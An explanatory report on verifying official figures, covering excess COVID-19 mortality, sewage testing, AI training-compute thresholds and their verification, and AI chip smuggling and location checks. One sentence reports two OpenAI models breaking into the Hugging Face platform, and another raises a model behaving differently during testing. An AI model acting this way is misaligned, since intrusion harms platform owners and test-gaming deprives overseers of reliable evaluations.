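Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected death records from 103 countries and territories into the World Mortality Dataset. They used each country's 2015 to 2019 records to estimate its expected deaths for each week or month of 2020, adjusting for season and for any steady rise or fall over the years. In Russia, monthly deaths had been falling by about 2,300 a year, so the expected number for 2020 was roughly 7,000 a month below the five-year average. Using that average as the baseline would have undercounted excess deaths by the same amount every month.

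They then divided excess deaths by official COVID-19 deaths. A ratio of 1 means that the two agree.

| Country | Data until | Official COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |
| Nicaragua | August 2020 | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| United States | June 2021 | 590,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 |
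| Germany | June 2021 | 90,000 | 39,000 | 0.4 |

Germany could have a ratio below 1 without inventing deaths, because social distancing also suppressed influenza and fewer people than usual died of other causes. The same effect makes excess mortality an underestimate of COVID-19 deaths elsewhere.

A high ratio doesn't prove lying either. Peru's ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.0 after the country adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures. More people might also have died of other diseases because hospitals were overwhelmed, but Karlinsky and Kobak doubted that this explained much. In Belgium's first wave, total weekly deaths roughly doubled, but the ratio stayed close to 1.

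They argued that the largest ratios strongly suggest deliberate misdiagnosis or underreporting. That is plausible for Tajikistan, where a shortage of tests would otherwise have to explain why the official count missed 99 of every 100 deaths. Poor testing and narrow definitions are enough to explain a ratio of 2 or 3. Suspiciously smooth daily counts can also point to false reporting, but excess mortality also provides an estimate of how many deaths are missing.

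This channel is only partly independent, because the records come from national statistics offices. It works when the officials who register deaths are separate from those who report the epidemic, or when nobody thinks to make the two sets of figures agree. A government can also stop publishing the records. China's statistics office told Karlinsky and Kobak that it did not have the data they wanted. Their dataset had sparse coverage of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and did not include Tanzania. Even good records arrive weeks or months late, so they are better for checking an earlier count than for triggering an emergency response.

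### What sewage can show

Sewage testing gives faster results. People infected with some viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, shed viral genetic material in their faeces. A laboratory can measure it in a sample from a treatment plant without anyone having to feel ill, see a doctor or agree to a test. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage although doctors had reported no case of paralysis, and the government offered extra vaccine doses to the city's children aged one to nine.

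Sewage testing can show that a virus is present and whether the amount is rising, but it can't provide a reliable number of cases. People shed very different amounts, rain dilutes the sample, and homes without a sewer connection don't contribute. The tests also don't show who is infected or how ill they are. A rule that takes effect at 1,000 cases would need a new threshold to use sewage data, probably a different one for each treatment works.

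The local government or water company usually controls sewage sampling, so a government that wants to hide an outbreak can decline to sample or to publish the results. Data from aircraft sewage are harder to withhold, because the country where a plane lands can test the sewage without asking the country where the flight began. These tests cover only people who fly and use the toilet on board, some of whom may have started their journey somewhere else.

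### Google Flu Trends and newer AI tools

In 2008 Google Flu Trends began estimating flu levels from people's Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to publish doctors' reports of flu-like illness, and Google Flu Trends aimed to give the same information within about a day. Its developers tested 50 million common search terms and kept the 45 that best matched past CDC data.

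With so many candidate search terms, some will fit by chance or just because they are popular in winter. The first version of Google's model badly underestimated the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring. Google revised the model, but David Lazer, a political scientist, and his colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. At times it predicted about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded. Lazer's team suspected that changes to Google's own search suggestions had altered what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

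Google Flu Trends became inaccurate because people's searches changed and the old relationship between searches and illness stopped holding. Nobody had tampered with the data or was trying to manipulate the estimates. Comparison with the CDC's slower count revealed the error, and Lazer and his colleagues found that a simple projection from CDC figures several weeks old would have been more accurate.

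More recent systems use AI mainly to find reports for people to check. WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, upgraded in October 2025, gathers news articles and other public information and uses AI to help analysts pick out possible outbreaks. This speeds up the search for unofficial reports, but WHO still has to ask the government concerned whether they are true. The system works less well where few journalists cover local health or where, as in Magufuli's Tanzania, people risk arrest for discussing an epidemic.

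Other models forecast how an outbreak will develop. PandemicLLM, which American researchers published in 2025, adapts a large language model to predict whether COVID-19 hospital admissions will rise or fall over the next few weeks. It combines past admissions with information about vaccination, government policy and new variants. Its developers tested it on past data from US states, which had fairly good hospital records. In a country that has stopped testing, the case count could fall because the epidemic is ending or only because infections are going undetected. In the second case, a forecast based on that count would be wrong however good the model was.

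## Can a regulator check how much compute trained a model?

Training compute should be easier to count than infections. A company has to reserve and pay for chips to train a large AI model, so it can estimate the number of operations before it starts. Outsiders see little of this information, and regulators still depend largely on the developer's own total.

### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds in practice. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers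 of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Three US states have set a threshold ten times as high. California came first, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with a law that also requires a yearly outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

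| Law | Threshold | What crossing it sets off | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the AI Office, model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; for developers with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | The attorney general, but with no routine check |
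| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Much the same duties as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit of the large developers from 2028 | An auditor that the developer hires, and the attorney general |

In all four cases the developer calculates the total training compute. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the transparency report for a new model to include its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not a compute figure. New York's report covers much the same items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

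The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

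The Illinois audit goes further, but it doesn't determine which companies exceed the compute threshold. Only a large developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶, or started to, has to hire an auditor, so a company that reports a total of 9 × 10²⁵ doesn't have to hire one. The auditor's independence is also limited. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between developer and auditor and forbids making payment depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Chinese companies do with their emissions laboratories. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2%.

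Two California laws from September 2026 set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), but SB 53 doesn't require developers to commission a compliance audit. The state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works.

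Revenue is easier for a US regulator to check than compute, since companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. New York originally defined a large developer by compute and switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But most of the duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute tests, so a regulator still needs the compute figure. According to outside estimates cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), few models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as of October 2025.

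The AI Office has the strongest powers of these regulators. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. These powers should let it ask for the records behind a compute estimate, though Gao doesn't list entering a data centre among them. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Much still depends on what companies volunteer. After OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

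### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission (2025) accepts two methods in its guidelines. One starts from the model and the other from the hardware.

A model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns, and its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. So:

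compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, the formula should include only the parameters used per token, because counting all of them would make the estimate far too high.

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the running time. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that goes into useful training, and it is below 100% partly because chips wait for data from each other. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they do a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

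If utilisation was really 30%, the same chips did only 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations in those 29 days, and the model is below the EU threshold. An inspector could count the chips and confirm the dates exactly and still not know whether the model crossed the threshold.

The EU accepts compute estimates within a 30% error margin, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵, so a wrong figure near the 10²⁵ threshold is weak evidence of lying. But no reasonable assumption about utilisation would bring the estimate for a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ below the threshold.

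Developers and regulators also have to agree on what to count. The EU total includes pretraining (the long first run over a huge body of text), later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's definition names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, but doesn't mention artificial data. A developer could correctly calculate different totals for the same model under the two sets of rules.

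In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggested counting everything that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, then listing specific exceptions. They also proposed using the two methods to check each other. If the parameters and tokens imply 8 × 10²⁴ but the hardware records imply 3 × 10²⁵, the developer would need to explain the difference. There may be a good reason for it, such as failed runs or experiments on the same chips.

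Comparing the two sets of records is most useful when they come from different people, as with the Tangshan steel mills. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has usage records, and Erben and colleagues noted that it might be able to confirm the usage without seeing the model. But a developer that owns its data centres holds both sets itself.

Without access to either, outsiders have only what the developer publishes. The Stack reported that when the EU guidelines came out in 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and couldn't say with confidence whether another 126, more than a third of the candidates, were also above that level.

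### Is compute a good proxy?

A regulator can act on compute before a model is finished, which is a large advantage over testing the finished model. Developers have to decide on the chips and the running time in advance, so Erben and colleagues suggested that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts small companies.

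Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. With the chips in the example, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips running for a month or 10,000 running for most of a year. A run of that size leaves traces with chip suppliers, electricity companies and many employees.

The main objection is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A fixed threshold can also become too broad as companies spend more. WilmerHale wrote in July 2025 that a significant number of developers had already passed the EU threshold.

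Models that reason at length before answering use more compute per question, and neither the EU nor California counts that compute toward the training total. Erben and colleagues concluded that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability had weakened because of this reasoning and the growing use of synthetic data and of training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts.

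They still considered compute the best measure available before release, but only for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, not for marking a fixed level of danger. They would also review the threshold regularly. This approach seems right, and it fits the EU's rules, under which crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

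California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a different objection when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, saying that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Xinhua reported that OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "capability-based" requirements, but a capability test can mislead if a model behaves differently during testing, as Volkswagen's cars did.

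### Counting chips and adding up their work

Most proposals for verifying compute come from research on treaties, under which the United States and China, for example, would each want evidence that the other was keeping to a limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assumed that a well-resourced government would try to defeat the checks. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country could use many of the same methods, and its task is easier because it can order the company to hand over records.

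The simplest method is to count chips. Inspectors visit a data centre, count its AI chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The count gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done. In the earlier example, 1,000 chips running at full speed would need almost four months to reach 10²⁵ operations. The regulator has to trust its inspectors and the cameras, and the operator has to allow both on site. Scher and Thiergart thought that inspections could start immediately because they need no new technology, but their scheme was a proposal and not yet in use. A count also doesn't show what the chips did, and because several data centres can share one training run, a low count at one site doesn't show that the company stayed under the threshold.

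"Compute accounting" is meant to fill that gap. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier confirms enough of the entries to show that the remaining chip-hours could not have trained a model above the threshold. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If confirmed jobs account for 6.5 million of them, the remaining 0.7 million could supply about 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, a tenth of the EU threshold. If the same share were unaccounted for every month, the unexplained compute could reach the threshold in ten months, so the verifier has to keep a running total.

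To confirm an entry, the verifier would rerun part of the job on a separate computer cluster and check whether the results matched. Both sides would have to trust that cluster, because the operator would load its code and data onto it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists building such trusted clusters among the tasks still to do, along with tests for code or data designed to fool the rerun.

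Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, could supply an independent total to compare with the register, and they could be added to existing data centres. As with any air monitor, the verifier would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them. The verifier would also need a reliable way to estimate operations from electricity use, which Baker and colleagues treat as an open research problem. This is the utilisation problem again, because the same chips can perform more or fewer operations with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if the operator was trying to mislead the verifier.

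### Watching the traffic

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap copies this traffic, so a verifier could check whether it matches the job the operator declared. In principle, this would prove much more than a power meter can, because the traffic contains details of the calculation. The operator would worry about theft of those details, and both sides would have to examine and approve the device. Baker and colleagues found no finished system. Researchers still need to find or design suitable taps, and to show that traffic can prove a cluster ran only the declared job.

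A cruder option is to limit the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart described groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the volume of data needed for a large shared training run. The verifier wouldn't have to see any code, but would need access to the site to be confident that nobody had added other connections. Scher and Thiergart expected engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, but this too was a proposal.

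*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent design, which would put a device on every data line between a cluster and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, the device calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It sends only the hash to the verifier, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the verifier.

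The verifier needs to check only a random sample of the records. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of all records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any computing, let the operator see everything that goes to the verifier and confirm that it consists only of hashes. Both sides still have to trust the physical monitoring of the site, because a line that bypassed the device would defeat the design.

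Cankaya and colleagues published a specification, not a working device. They estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a perfect version would not prove that no secret training took place, but it would make it very hard to get the results out through the monitored lines. The later checks are also unfinished, because large AI models don't always produce exactly the same output when someone repeats a calculation.

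### Protected servers and willing witnesses

Another group of proposals would put the monitor next to the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a protective enclosure that would hold each AI chip and a small secure processor, which would produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done. Besides revealing tampering, the device would disable itself if it detected interference.

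This could prove the most about a chip's work, but it also requires the most trust in the designers, the factory and everyone who handles the device on the way to the data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the device jointly, or each supply one of two processors whose outputs have to match. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

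Some AI chips already have related security features, which companies use to protect their data, but Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial designs are often not secure enough for use between governments. Their own version of the full system is still a proposal. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that engineers could design and test one version of the full system in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

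The methods closest to being ready rely on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simple and well tested elsewhere, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The EU already has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. A whistleblower could reveal that a developer's spreadsheet was false and, unlike a power meter, could also provide evidence of intent, as Southern Water's internal records did.

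Baker and colleagues expect that someone could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. So for now, a regulator can roughly check a declared total by comparing the developer's two estimates and questioning its staff. It can detect a figure that is several times too low, but it can't reliably tell whether a total within 30% of the threshold is above or below it.

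### Facilities that nobody has declared

The checks described so far all assume that the verifier knows about the data centre. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared data centres and collections of chips as a separate goal, because even a perfect record of the known sites doesn't cover the others. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing entirely from the scope of their device.

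Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, while intelligence agencies look for any that are unregistered. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain, but argue that this matters less because the most powerful models need so much more. That argument weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on searches for secret buildings and would track chips from the factory instead, which depends on detecting chip smuggling and checking where chips are.

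## Can governments tell where AI chips are?

Tracking chips from the factory works only if someone knows where they go afterwards. The United States has needed to know this since 2022, when it began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Under those rules, a chip that is legal in Singapore can be illegal in Shenzhen, so its location can determine whether anyone has broken the law.

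Location matters for compute thresholds too, because a government that loses track of enough chips can't rule out a large training run at an undeclared site.

A chip's location doesn't always show whether someone broke the rules. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses a US decision to sell China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that export rules had restricted. An H200 in China may have arrived legally, so a regulator has to compare the chip's location with what the seller had permission to ship.

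### Why the record weakens with each sale

Nvidia and other chip designers often don't sell directly to the company that will use the chip. A server manufacturer may build it into a machine, which then passes through a distributor and a reseller. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Most chips sold abroad also come from factories outside the United States, so US police are less likely to notice or stop a diversion.

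Each company in the chain knows its own customer but largely has to take that customer's word about the next buyer. If a chip changes hands four times and each seller is right about its destination 95% of the time, all four will be right only 81% of the time, and no single company can see which seller was wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

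In May 2025, Huang had said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts this with his Senate testimony, in which he accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations and site checks abroad. But an analyst quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. According to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments. These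 trackers help only with shipments officials already suspect.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a chip's route from records that the American sellers don't control. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. These likely routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

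### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but news reports identify it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a US company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

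The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents presented it as their final user. It alleges that large numbers of the servers then went to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Around that time, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion.

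The Justice Department gave the $2.5 billion figure for the company's purchases, and quantified the diversion only for those few weeks. Some news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers.

The company still had to look as though it owned the servers. According to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposedly storing the real ones. Supermicro's compliance staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. In December the defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by a Commerce Department officer.

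A replica like this fools an inspector the way spoofing fools a sensor. It can pass only if the inspector checks the labels but not whether the machines work. Switching on a random sample of the machines would have exposed it.

Two other weaknesses probably helped the scheme. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared for the Commerce inspection, so it wasn't a surprise. The theory of inspection games explains why surprise matters. The August audit also wasn't fully independent. Even if the auditors were honest, they worked for a company whose co-founder allegedly helped run the scheme.

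Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The detailed account of the replicas still comes from the indictment, and Sun's plea doesn't prove it against anyone else. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

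Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports. The trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

On 8 December prosecutors announced that they had added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao, a Chinese citizen whom the department calls a fugitive, allegedly used several companies to hide that the orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)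 reports that, according to prosecutors, some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. The charges don't accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

If the new allegation is true, a seller could have checked its direct customer, found a real company with real managers, and still not known who would use the servers.

### How many chips are missing?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

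The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, built statistical models to estimate the rest, but they have to assume what share of smuggling is undetected. Suppose the known schemes moved 100,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the total is 200,000, and if 90% is hidden, it is a million. Feldgoise said nobody knows which is closer.

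If a tenth of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips worked together, each at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the US state laws, in about two months. Someone would have to gather those 45,000 chips in well-connected data centres, and the estimate doesn't show that anyone has. Chips scattered among many small buyers would be far less useful for training a large model.

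### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks are meant to replace the sales record with a measurement. The most promising kind, a delay-based check, relies on a signal's travel time. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

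Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of Singapore and rules out Hong Kong. A reply in 30 milliseconds doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip to Hong Kong, since it could still be in Singapore on a slow connection.

More servers make the check more precise. If one server shows that the chip is within 400 km of Singapore and another shows that it is within 300 km of Kuala Lumpur, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. The regulator needs trusted servers reasonably close to the places where chips are supposed to be, or the circles will be too large to help.

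Timing alone shows that something answered quickly, but not which chip answered. Attestation identifies the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key, and the server checks the signature against a record of the chip's identity. If the server includes a new random number in each message and the chip has to sign that number, nobody can reuse an old reply. The regulator then knows that the chip was within the calculated distance when it replied, provided that the key is still secret and still inside the chip.

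This would have been much harder for the dummy servers to pass, because a replica without a working chip can't sign anything. The actual chips might not have supported the test either. The indictment listed Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the restricted chips. Nvidia says the attestation its tracking tool relies on works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The B200 is a Blackwell chip, but the H100 and H200 are older.

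Satellite navigation is more precise than a delay-based check, but false ship positions show that a reported position can be far from the true one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that delay-based checks would be harder to falsify and still precise enough for export controls. It also finds that software alone could probably run these checks on chips in the near future, at fairly low cost, and recommends combining them with a central register of chips. Without a register, a regulator could confirm the location of the chips that reply but wouldn't know how many others should have replied.

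A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage, switched off or in another country. If a rule counted only the chips that replied, the results would look best when the smuggled ones didn't. The EPA has a similar problem when it ignores days without air quality data. A useful rule would have to set a limit on how long a chip can go without replying before its owner has to explain.

### CSET's comparison of five methods

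CSET's Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared delay-based checks with the alternatives in a report published in October 2026. They reviewed five categories:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, studying the networks a chip connects to, and delay-based checks

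The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two methods would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more per dollar in any scenario. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one convenient assumption about costs or smuggling. But all the scenarios came from the same model, so they can't show how either method would perform against real smugglers.

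Location checks also differ in what they can reveal, not only in cost per detected chip. A delay-based check can show BIS that a chip probably isn't where it should be, but someone may have to visit the site to find out why. Feldgoise recommended physical inspections as a supplement for this reason. The Supermicro case suggests that an inspection is only as secure as the test the inspector carries out.

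The researchers acknowledged that delay-based checks have serious limitations. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart, so a chip could be moved from an approved building to an unapproved one nearby and still pass the check. The method also cannot show who is using a chip. According to the same report, well-resourced adversaries might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

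Feldgoise said that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. In the deterrence condition, the checks would raise p by an unknown amount and reduce the profit from diversion. A method can therefore be worth having even if the largest smuggling networks evade it, as long as it catches or deters enough of the others.

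### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These could include regular location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

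The sponsors said the technology already existed. Supporters also argue that location checks would make it safer to approve exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without them, BIS must either restrict sales so broadly that buyers turn to Chinese chips or approve more sales and accept more smuggling.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was less doubtful in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster added that Nvidia never put this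 in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Nvidia has since made the infeasibility argument harder to defend. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free location-checking tool. The tool uses data from the servers and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

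Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That shows it can run at a useful scale, but it is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. Companies that hold missing chips are the least likely to cooperate.

An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be doing routine work for a US business, or it could be helping to train a model for a middleman linked to China. The second point is stronger. A regulator can learn something from occasional checks without tracking every chip in real time, but even a perfect location wouldn't distinguish those two cases.

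Another objection is that software that reports to an outside server gives attackers a new target, and foreign buyers may worry about what else it reports. The security risk depends heavily on the design. A chip that only signs a short reply reveals much less than one that sends detailed usage data, and neither has to allow remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that delay-based checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. Buyers would still need a way to confirm that the software did only what its designers claimed.

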